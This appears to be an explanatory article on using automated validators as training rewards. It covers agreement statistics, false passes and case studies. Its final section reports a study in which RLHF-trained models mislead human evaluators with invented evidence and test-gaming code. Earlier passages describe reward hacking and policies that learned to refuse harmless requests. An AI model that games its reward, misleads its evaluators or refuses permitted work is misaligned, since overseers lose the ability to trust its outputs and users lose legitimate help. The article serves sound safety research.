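# Agreement with human judgement as grounds for using an automated validator as a training reward

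## The validator, the reward and the argument from agreement

An automated validator is a program that scores the outputs of a language model. Developers can use it to measure a finished model or to supply the reward, which is the number that training pushes a model to increase. They often defend using it as a reward by citing its agreement with human judgement, meaning that its scores closely match the labels people gave to the same outputs. The argument is that if the validator judges as people do, a model that scores well with it should also satisfy people, and if the labels concern safety, training should make the model safer. This argument needs several premises, and close agreement supports only one of them.

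### What a validator is

One kind of validator is a reward model, typically a language model with an added output layer that returns a number instead of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a safety reward model, which could also be called a safety classifier. The developers trained it on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives an output and instructions for grading it, and a rubric grader is a judge whose instructions are a weighted checklist. Any of these validators can give a false pass, accepting a harmful or wrong output, or a false alarm, rejecting an acceptable one.

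Training produces too many outputs for people to score them all. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, drew 32 outputs for each of 64 prompts at every training step, so 2,048 outputs had to be scored before the model could be updated. At two minutes each, one person would need 68 hours for a single step. People also can't label the outputs in advance, because the policy (the model in training, seen as a distribution over outputs for each prompt) changes with every step and writes new ones. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, add that human safety data can go out of date when the guidelines change, and that replacing it is slow and expensive. So people label a few hundred or a few thousand outputs, and the validator scores the rest.

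Some tasks need no judgement, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the key or run code against tests. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek's developers relied on such checks when they first trained for reasoning. They deliberately excluded learned reward models to prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the reward's errors, without the improvement it is meant to measure. They added reward models later for helpfulness and safety. There is no answer key for whether a reply to a distressed user is safe, so training has to rely on somebody's judgement or an imitation of it.

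### How a score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning turns scores into changes in the model. The policy writes outputs, the validator scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less so, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt, collects their scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives each output an advantage:

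$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes an output more likely if it scores above the group's mean, which gives it a positive advantage, and less likely if it scores below, which gives it a negative one. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, sets a small minimum for the standard deviation, which prevents division by almost zero when all the scores are nearly equal.

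Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages in secret, and the policy writes eight replies. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | Content | Validator's score | Advantage | A careful reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apologises, warns about the law, then explains how to install a spying app | 0.9 | +1.6 | harmful |
| 2 | Declines and suggests talking to the partner | 0.7 | +0.8 | safe |
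| 3 | Declines and suggests counselling | 0.7 | +0.8 | safe |
| 4 | Declines in one curt sentence | 0.6 | +0.4 | safe |
| 5 | Declines, but names an app that would do it | 0.4 | −0.4 | harmful |
| 6 | Describes the method in outline | 0.3 | −0.8 | harmful |
| 7 | Gives half of the instructions | 0.3 | −0.8 | harmful |
| 8 | Gives full instructions | 0.1 | −1.6 | harmful |

The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so reply 1 has an advantage of (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 1.6. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of the reply, including the harmful instructions.

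With a pass mark of 0.5, the validator and the careful reader agree on seven replies out of eight, or 87.5%, which would look respectable in a published agreement study. But reply 1, the one they disagree on, receives the largest positive advantage, 1.6 out of a total of 3.6. It also reduces the advantages of the good replies. If the validator had given reply 1 a score of 0.1, the mean score would have been 0.4, and replies 2 and 3 would have had advantages of about 1.3 instead of 0.8.

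The pressure continues because GRPO judges each score against the mean of its group. If the policy learns to write mostly replies of the first kind, the group mean may rise to 0.8. An honest refusal that still scores 0.7 will then be below average, and GRPO will make honest refusals rarer.

Clipping and a KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the validator's score was right. Clipping removes the incentive to move an output's probability beyond a set range in one round of updates. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting distribution, although Lambert notes that many developers who train for reasoning now switch it off.

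### Measuring a model and shaping one

A validator's errors have different effects in measurement and in training. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable dynamics in AI, uses a language-model judge to mark violations of a rubric. Six annotators each labelled 30 responses, and the judge matched them 86.7% of the time, while the annotators matched each other 88.9% of the time. That agreement is a decent defence of using the judge for measurement, where its errors make a model's reported violation rate somewhat too high or too low but do not change the model. In training, errors change the model's behaviour, and it learns to produce more of the outputs that the judge wrongly rewards. Bhattarai and colleagues observe that most earlier work used such judges only for evaluation, and that using one inside the training loop makes its reliability a central methodological question.

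Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Lambert distinguishes this problem from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward increasingly diverges from what people wanted. Testing on fresh prompts with the same validator therefore cannot expose the problem. *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture that accompanies the book, calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it describes a learned model of data that itself only partly captures what people want.

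### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument from agreement runs as follows.

1. The validator agrees with people on a test set.
2. Those people's judgements track real safety.
3. The agreement holds on the outputs that training will produce.
4. Where it fails, human audits notice in time.

The conclusion is that training against the validator will make the policy safer, or that somebody will soon find out if it does not. If people regularly read what the policy writes (premise 4), a developer can tolerate some doubt about how the validator will perform during training (premise 3). Reading the outputs does not offer the same protection if premise 2 is false, because an auditor who shares the annotators' blind spot will approve the same bad outputs that the validator approved.

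An agreement study provides evidence about premise 1. People and the validator label the same outputs, ideally ones that weren't used to build the validator, and researchers count the matches. The study provides no evidence about premise 2, because it treats the human labels as correct. Checking those labels requires independent evidence, such as expert knowledge or what happens to users. For example, Mu and colleagues found that some of their annotators, when ranking replies to messages about self-harm, preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped a user in another country. A validator that agreed perfectly with these annotators would have taught the model to give everyone the US number.

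Premise 3 requires human labels on outputs from a policy that has already trained against the validator, preferably for a long time. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) shows how such labels can be collected. Three annotators rated 50 responses from each of three training environments without knowing which model or training step had produced them. Responses from the last third of training were three times as likely to be sampled. However, these ratings were used to check a separate judge that measured harm, and the argument from agreement requires the same check on the judge that supplied the reward.

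Evidence for premise 4 concerns how the audits were done: how many outputs people read, when in the run they read them, whether they knew the validator's scores, and whether the audits have ever caught a deliberately planted failure. A record with no failures is weak evidence on its own, because the audits may have missed some.

### The argument in use

Rule-Based Rewards, which OpenAI described in 2024, is an early and unusually well-documented case. Mu and colleagues broke a safety policy into short statements that are true or false of a reply, such as "contains an apology" or "contains disallowed content". A grader, itself a language model, estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement holds for a completion $c$ to a prompt $p$. A weighted sum of these estimates joins the score $R_{\text{rm}}$ of an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

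$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

The team fitted the weights $w_i$ on synthetic examples, so that ideal replies would rank above flawed ones, and trained the policy on the weighted total with an older algorithm related to GRPO. The human judgement in the grader came from 518 completions that the researchers labelled by hand and called the Gold set. They ran the grader on this set, read its mistakes, rewrote its prompts and ran it again. The largest grader reached a mean accuracy of 93.6%. Because the researchers tuned the prompts on the same set, this figure probably overstates the grader's accuracy somewhat.

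The team also used the grader to evaluate the trained policy, and acknowledged that errors in the reward and errors in the evaluation might coincide. Its first answer was that the grader had high accuracy on the Gold set. This argument from agreement relies on synthetic replies that existed before training, although the concern was about replies that training produced. The team also offered evidence from the trained policy's replies. On unsafe prompts from a public collection, two other automated tools came within one percentage point of the grader's safety figure for the policy. Researchers from the team also labelled replies to 353 prompts with the model names hidden. They found 97.3% of the policy's replies free of unsafe content, and 97.0% of its replies to harmless requests free of needless refusal. A policy that learned from human safety rankings scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures.

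The experiments with smaller graders are harder to reconcile with relying on an average agreement figure. The smallest grader had a mean accuracy of 43.8%, worse than a coin toss, yet the resulting policy's safety stayed about constant across grader sizes. The policy became less willing to answer instead. The direction of the grader's errors mattered more here than their number. With the weights applied, the reward from the smallest grader ranked a worse reply above the ideal one in about 5% of comparisons for requests that called for a firm refusal, but in about 33% for harmless requests, so the policy learned to refuse.

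Human labels did not prevent the same outcome. The team's first reward model trained on human rankings produced a policy that refused every harmless request in the evaluation set and so earned a "perfect" safety score. The rankings for harmless requests contained too few examples of bad refusals, which the researchers discovered only after the training run. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used the rule-based method since the launch of GPT-4, and warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight.

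Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer much the same defence in *SAVeR²*, with a more open caveat. They train reasoning models with GRPO on four scores from GPT-4o: whether the reasoning recognises a harmful request, whether reasoning and answer stay free of harmful content, whether the two are consistent, and whether the answer is useful. Human annotators scored held-out responses on the same four points and agreed with GPT-4o in 90% to 94% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was between 0.78 and 0.87. Sun and colleagues take this as support for the training signals, "while not ruling out systematic grader biases". This is a large concession because the GRPO step above amplifies systematic bias. If GPT-4o consistently overscores replies with a certain feature, the policy learns to produce that feature, whereas random errors push it in no consistent direction.

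Sun and colleagues also checked outputs after training, which bears more directly on the result. People labelled every sampled output of the trained model safe, and Llama Guard, a separate classifier used for evaluation, agreed in 99% of cases. The labels are evidence that the sampled outputs were safe, but because the sample contained no unsafe outputs, the agreement does not show whether Llama Guard would have caught one. The team also replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader. The grader's mean error against human scores doubled, from 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the trained model's average on two safety benchmarks fell only from 98.7% to 97.5%, a result similar to OpenAI's with smaller graders. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model draws on its own ability to reason about safety. A less favourable explanation is that refusing plainly harmful requests is easy to reward,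 so even a rough grader suffices, and benchmarks made of such requests would not reveal subtler damage.

Bhattarai and colleagues went ahead without premise 1. Their task was answering scientific questions rather than safety, but the step from score to reward is the same. A judge, GPT-OSS-20B, graded each answer against a weighted checklist while looking at a source passage that the policy never saw. They say they have not yet measured the judge's agreement with people or with other judges, and they do not treat its reliability as settled. They instead list safeguards: little randomness in the judge's decoding, a zero for any malformed verdict, the source passage as grounding, and regular tests on held-out questions. They also show that if the errors on $M$ equally weighted criteria are independent, the variance of the total error falls by a factor of $M$, but they note that errors shared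 across criteria do not average out.

The policy's score on held-out questions, as graded by the judge, rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Bhattarai and colleagues concede that this result cannot rule out reward hacking, because the same judge family supplied the reward. Their better evidence comes from four benchmarks with answer keys, which are scored without the judge. Accuracy on these rose by 5.1 points on average, including 8.1 points on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond and 0.9 on the school mathematics of GSM8K. These figures come from a single training run and have no confidence intervals. Some real improvement therefore seems likely. Human labels on the trained policy's answers could show how much of the 45.6-point gain on the judge's own scale reflects better answers and how much reflects skill at satisfying GPT-OSS-20B.

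## What an agreement figure measures

Developers usually cite a single figure to support premise 1, that the validator agrees with people on a test set. The figure depends on the statistic used, how much of the sample is harmful, and which outputs the researchers chose to label. Two validators with the same figure can therefore have very different effects as rewards.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

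Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the validator's verdict matches the human label. It doesn't correct for matches that would occur by chance, which is a serious fault when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose people label 1,000 outputs and find 40 of them harmful. Validator A, which passes everything, agrees with people on the 960 safe outputs, or 96% of the time, but catches none of the harmful ones.

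Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. People call 96% of the outputs safe and validator A calls 100% safe, so $p_e = 0.96 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0 = 0.96$. This equals $p_o$, so kappa is 0.

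Validator B catches 30 of the 40 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 20 safe ones. Its agreement is 97%, only one percentage point higher. But $p_e$ is $0.96 \times 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.05 = 0.914$, so kappa is 0.056 / 0.086, or about 0.65. Kappa separates the two validators far better than percent agreement does, but validator B still passes a quarter of the harmful outputs.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) contains a small real case that resembles validator A. On 54 outputs, a language-model judge agreed with the author's safety-risk labels 72.2% of the time. Answering "no risk" every time would have scored 79.6%. Kappa was 0.14, and the judge missed all 11 outputs the author had labelled risky. A reader who saw only the 72.2% figure would have had no sign of this problem. The evidence is thin, since one person wrote the test items and supplied all the labels.

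Kappa can also mislead in the other direction when violations are very rare, because $p_e$ is then close to 1 and a few disagreements are enough to pull kappa down to zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on file-reading violations but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa for this reason. A kappa near zero may mean that the validator is useless or that the sample contained too few harmful outputs to tell.

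Adding harmful outputs to the sample helps, but it changes both agreement and kappa. If half of the outputs were harmful and validator B kept the same error rates, its agreement would fall from 97% to 86% while its kappa rose from 0.65 to 0.73. With only 4 harmful outputs in 1,000, agreement would be 98% and kappa 0.21. Both statistics depend on the share of harmful outputs in the test set as well as on the validator, so comparing figures from different test sets is risky.

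In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that experts had compared. Percent agreement ran from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51, with a gap of 34 to 41 points between the two. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of it. If the three labels (first answer better, second better, tie) were used equally, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentages leave out the pairs that people called a tie, but their kappas apparently include them. Their advice to report kappa first is still sound.

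### False passes and false alarms

Both statistics merge two kinds of error. The table adds two more validators to the example.

| Validator | Harmful outputs caught (of 40) | Safe outputs flagged (of 960) | Agreement | Kappa | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 96% | 0 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 97% | 0.65 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 97% | 0.71 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 5 | 98.5% | 0.79 | 10 |

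Validator D scores higher than validator C on both agreement and kappa, but D passes ten harmful outputs and C passes none. For a training reward, this difference matters more than the rest of the table, because a harmful output can get a passing score only through a false pass. False alarms do a different kind of damage by withholding reward from acceptable outputs. In Mu and colleagues' experiments with small graders, they led the policy to refuse harmless requests. But a policy is not rewarded for producing outputs that set off false alarms.

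In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend averaging the share of harmful outputs caught and the share of safe outputs passed. On this measure C scores 98% and D 87%, which ranks them correctly here. They designed the measure for choosing a judge to compare models by their violation rates. It weights the two error rates equally, but someone choosing a reward will usually want to see them separately.

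Studies that report false alarms and missed harm separately find large imbalances between them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four automated judges with majority human labels on 596 completions. When Qwen2.5-7B flagged a completion as harmful, it was right 94% of the time, but it flagged only 17% of the harmful completions. Neither figure can be inferred from its overall accuracy of 62%. A purpose-built classifier flagged 97% of the harmful completions but raised more false alarms.

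In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Under one prompt, Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about twenty to one. ChatGPT did the opposite. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably improve agreement, but it shifted the judges' thresholds, and Fanar's ratio fell to about five to one. Fanar's built-in safety filter also blocked it from judging some responses, disproportionately the violating ones, so judgements were missing for some of the responses a safety check most needs to catch.

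### Statistics for graded scores

Most rewards are graded scores, and standard kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. Krippendorff's alpha can weigh mismatches by their size:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed among the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can weight disagreements by size, so on a five-point harm scale, a 4 against a 5 can count for little and a 1 against a 5 for a lot. Alpha also works with more than two raters, but if five people and one judge are included in the same calculation, close agreement among the people can keep alpha high even when the judge is far off. Like kappa, alpha doesn't distinguish scores that are too lenient from scores that are too harsh.

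Rank correlation, often Spearman's $\rho$, measures how similarly two raters order a set of items. It ignores the level of the scores and depends heavily on what the items are. *EUDAIMONIA* had three judges score the same responses from 26 models. For every pair of judges, the model rankings correlated at 0.96 or more. But pairs of judges gave the same verdict on only 74% to 86% of individual responses, and GPT-5.4 gave every model a higher violation rate than Claude-Opus-4.6 did, by up to 12.8 points. These judges are interchangeable for ranking models but would not be interchangeable as rewards, because training compares individual responses to the same prompt.

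AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen safe output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one. It does not depend on a pass mark or on how rare harm is. However, it counts every misordered pair equally, wherever it falls in the range. Suppose 39 of the 40 harmful outputs in the example score below every safe output, and the fortieth scores above them all. The validator orders 39 of every 40 harmful–safe pairs correctly, which gives an excellent AUC of 0.975. But the highest-scoring output of the thousand is harmful, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

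A validator that returns probabilities is calibrated if they match how often outputs are safe. For example, 90% of the outputs it rates 90% likely to be safe should be safe. A validator that gave all 1,000 outputs a 96% chance of being safe would be perfectly calibrated on this sample but unable to distinguish safe outputs from unsafe ones. Norman and colleagues left calibration for future work because most of the providers in their study did not expose the token probabilities needed to measure it.

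### The human–human ceiling

People disagree with each other too, partly because they differ over what is harmful. Researchers therefore often compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, and treat the agreement between people as a ceiling. EUDAIMONIA reports a kappa of 0.71 between judge and human and 0.76 between humans in its first validation, on 90 responses, and concludes that the judge is about as consistent with the annotators as they are with each other.

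A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so the rate of agreement between people is not strictly a ceiling. Suppose that every response has a correct label and that each person independently finds it with probability $a$. Two people then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, and a perfect judge would agree with each of them with probability $a$. EUDAIMONIA's annotators agreed 88.9% of the time, which makes $a$ about 0.94, so a perfect judge would have matched them about 94% of the time. The judge actually matched them 86.7% of the time. Under the same assumptions, this implies that it errs on about 8% of responses and a person on about 6%.

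A judge can also pass or fail depending on whose labels it is compared with. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) checked a Claude judge on 300 responses to Bengali prompts. The judge's kappa was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.56 with the other, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.59. Only the first figure is above the paper's threshold of 0.65.

A judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still make errors that people don't make. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) used judges to grade answers to riddles. The judges' kappa with human graders was about 0.8, close to the graders' agreement with each other. But individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of answers that were valid alternatives to the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply correct. The judges also shared about two thirds of their errors, so a second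 judge would have caught only a minority of them.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when users contradict them, using a judge to sort responses into four outcomes for the disputed claim. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52 on 320 responses, and two experts reached 0.54 with each other on a subset of 100. The paper suggests that the categories are hard to tell apart. But where both experts agreed on the outcome, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This casts doubt on the paper's explanation, because a judge that struggled only where the experts did should have done well on those cases. Merging the four outcomes into two, according to whether the model kept or dropped its claim, raised the match to 85.2%.

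### Which outputs the validations sampled

EUDAIMONIA's first study spread 90 responses over nine rules about social behaviour, so a second study took 20 new responses for each rule. Overall kappa was 0.65 between judge and human and 0.73 between humans. On flattery, two people agreed 90% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time. Both studies sampled only replies to opening messages. The benchmark included a query only if Claude-Opus-4.6, the judge being validated, had found a violation in some model's reply to it. Violations that Claude-Opus-4.6 cannot recognise were therefore less likely to reach the annotators.

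*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with research misconduct. Each scenario appears in four framings, from blatant to disguised, and in a harmless version. Three people labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of these five versions. GPT-5.5, the main judge, matched the majority label 90.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.857. For "Covert" prompts, which describe the misconduct in ordinary research language, agreement fell to 77.7% and kappa to 0.545. The annotators also found these difficult, agreeing unanimously on only 77.2% of the responses.

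Agreement was 96.5% on the "Most Covert" prompts, which ask for a concrete product such as a finished table row, so disguise alone does not explain the drop. The pooled kappa is for an equal mixture of five kinds of prompt, so a training run with a different mixture would need a different figure. The sample excluded long conversations and agents that use tools, and most models' replies were capped at 400 tokens.

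*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports the lowest headline figure. Its automated judge, built on Llama-3.1-8B, classified each model reply into one of six categories from the reply alone. One person labelled 105 replies and agreed with the judge on 72 of them, or 68.6%, for a kappa of 0.564. Agreement varied widely by category. The judge matched 35 of the 38 replies that the person labelled compliance and 18 of the 21 refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled "safe help", in which a model limits harmful assistance and offers a safe alternative. It labelled 15 of those 27 compliance. A reward that used the judge's labels to penalise compliance with harmful requests would therefore penalise many careful partial answers.

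Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disagreements and found that some were the human rater's mistakes. For example, the rater had put four replies in a rare category whose definition they did not fit. The sample came entirely from three frontier models, whereas ten open-weight models had written nearly all of the roughly 2.4 million replies that the judge labelled.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. ARES searches for prompts on which a model and its reward model fail together, then retrains both. Three security researchers labelled 100 prompt–response pairs drawn at random from the search. They agreed with the automated judge on every response it had marked safe and on 96% of those it had marked unsafe. The agreement on safe responses is more valuable, because it means the sample contained no false passes, but it was also easier to achieve, because those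 responses were explicit refusals.

The reward came from a separate reward model, not from the judge in this check. Liang and colleagues present this separation as protection against circularity. It offers some protection, but it also means that the 96% figure is not evidence about the reward model, whose blind spots ARES was built to repair. The sampled responses date from before the repair, so they do not show what the retrained model writes either.

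The way researchers choose outputs for labelling can hide one kind of error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected more than 6,000 human labels on responses to adversarial prompts, but only for responses that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. Such a sample can reveal harmless responses that the first judge flagged, but not harmful ones that it passed.

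### Judges that are consistent and wrong

Some validations report how well a judge agrees with itself, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. One that always picked the first of two answers would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues measured this self-agreement, which they call test–retest reliability, by running judges several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, the highest of the judges they tested this way. Yet when it compared two answers, it favoured the same position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared in both positions. Its kappa was only 0.29 on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively correct answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge agreed with itself more than with the human rater, though the gap was smaller. Its kappa was 0.747 between differently worded versions of its prompt and 0.564 with the rater.

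Agreement between different judges is only slightly better evidence. On SciIntBench's Covert prompts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict 92.4% of the time, but each matched the human majority on only about 77% of the audited responses. The two models, though from different companies, seem to have disagreed with the human labels largely on the same responses.

Sometimes the cause is the question researchers ask the judge. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge meant to count false assertions by AI agents. It instead counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring, so neither a stronger judge nor a second opinion would have removed it.

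In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured steadiness and responsiveness separately. Judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only surface features of a text changed, but 0.319 for responding when the property they were supposed to judge changed. They usually detected when a claim had become broader but mostly missed when it had become more definite.

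Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found a similar split with a simpler test. When shown 102 pairs of identical answers, neither of the two models in the main study ever preferred one copy to the other. When the answers differed in quality, one of these models, under strict instructions, chose the better answer only 59% of the time, with ties counted as misses. In a larger test of 485 items, another judge under the same kind of instructions passed the study's overall thresholds but chose the better answer on only 58 of the 154 items about following precise instructions.

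## Human judgement as the standard for safety

An agreement study treats the human label as correct. Premise 2 is that this label tracks real safety, and whether it does depends on the kind of human judgement the researchers collected.

### Four things called human judgement

A preference is a rater's choice between two outputs. A policy verdict is a rater's decision on whether an output breaks written rules. An expert verdict comes from someone trained in the subject, such as a doctor reading medical advice. Harm in use is the harm people suffer after acting on an output. It is an outcome rather than a judgement, but developers collect preferences and verdicts as substitutes for it.

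Suppose a user writes that their knee hurts after running and asks what to take. Reply A recommends ibuprofen, gives the usual dose and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. Reply B first asks which other medicines the user takes. Many raters would prefer reply A because it answers the question. Reply A would also pass a written policy that forbids dangerous instructions and requires a referral to a doctor. But the user takes lithium, and ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a toxic level. If the user mentioned the lithium, a pharmacist would reject reply A, but raters who don't know about the interaction might still prefer it. If the user didn't mention it, the pharmacist might also approve reply A, and the user could still be harmed.

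Reply A omits a question it should have asked, and a policy that only lists forbidden content cannot detect that fault. Gringras, a physician at Harvard's school of public health, argues that the major safety benchmarks and the language-model judges used in training share this gap. Gringras built IatroBench, a set of sixty clinical scenarios, to score harmful content and harmful omissions separately.

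### Clinicians' preferences and their safety ratings

Preferences can be an unreliable guide to safety even when the raters are experts. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues collected 18,685 pairwise judgements from 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries on the outputs of 13 language models. The clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for unsafe, misleading or inadequate content. Models that the clinicians often preferred still received many negative scores.

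A longer version, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), extends the data to 26,804 judgements. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, received negative harmlessness scores in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper uses this 10.8-point gap as its main example, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second most preferred model, which weakens the example. Llama 3.3 is a stronger one, with a rate of 6.8% and a preference rank of eleventh out of twelve. The tabulated rates for the twelve models imply a rank correlation of almost zero between preference and harmlessness failures, although one of the paper's charts shows −0.64.

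These comparisons between models are unreliable because different models answered different questions. People in each medical specialty chose which models to test, and the difficulty of the questions varied widely. Clinicians gave a negative score for harmlessness or accuracy to 0.5% of answers in endocrinology and to 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms.

A better test compares two answers scored by the same clinician, which Elhassan and colleagues could do for about 5,160 pairs.

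| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Same score | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When the clinician gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, they preferred the one they had scored as safer about 93% of the time. This link is much closer than the paper's title suggests. The figure may be somewhat inflated, since a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything.

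The ties are a bigger problem for training. In 42% of pairs, something other than harmlessness decided the choice, and a reward model trained on these choices will learn whatever that was. In Elhassan and colleagues' statistical models, length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.588 against 0.551. All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily. Completeness is also arguably part of good medical advice.

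The tendency to prefer longer answers is harder to defend, because long answers received negative harmlessness scores in 49.7% of ratings and short ones in 22.6%. Harder questions may explain part of that difference. Still, training a policy on these preferences would reward length and provide little reward for care. The paper proposes reversing a preference whenever the clinician scored the rejected answer as safer or more accurate. This would change at most about 6% of the pairs and would not affect those in which the clinician scored both answers the same.

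*Fully Open Meditron* (2026), a paper on openly documented medical models, shows how an automated judge can match clinicians overall but miss harmlessness. Excluding ties, its judge had a kappa of 0.487 with a panel of clinicians, while individual clinicians averaged 0.544 with the rest of the panel. The paper calls the judge statistically indistinguishable from a typical rater because its kappa is within two standard deviations of the human mean. But the standard deviation was 0.285, so a judge that guessed at random, with a kappa of zero, would also fall within that range.

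The scores on individual criteria are more informative. On harmlessness, clinicians scored chosen answers 0.76 points higher than rejected ones, while the judge scored them only 0.03 points higher. The judge's gaps were small on every criterion, but on reasoning, relevance and communication they were between 0.24 and 0.32. Used as a reward, this judge would barely distinguish a harmless answer from a harmful one.

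Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that even the clinicians' scores are proxies for clinical quality and do not measure what happens to patients, including whether they are harmed.

### Outputs that mislead the evaluators

Training can also make outputs harder for people to judge. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward that imitates human judgements. The team chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could count the evaluators' mistakes. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote code.

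For the reading task, the team trained one policy against a reward model built from human evaluations of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

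The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who programmed in Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
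|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training the policies raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the correctness of the outputs. In the reading task, the trained policies supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. In programming, the trained policy wrote tangled code that failed the full test suite but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

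The programming reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators correlated with each other (0.63). The full test suite, which defined correctness, correlated with the evaluators at only 0.49. A developer who chose the reward that agreed more with the evaluators would therefore have chosen the worse one. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the policies became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

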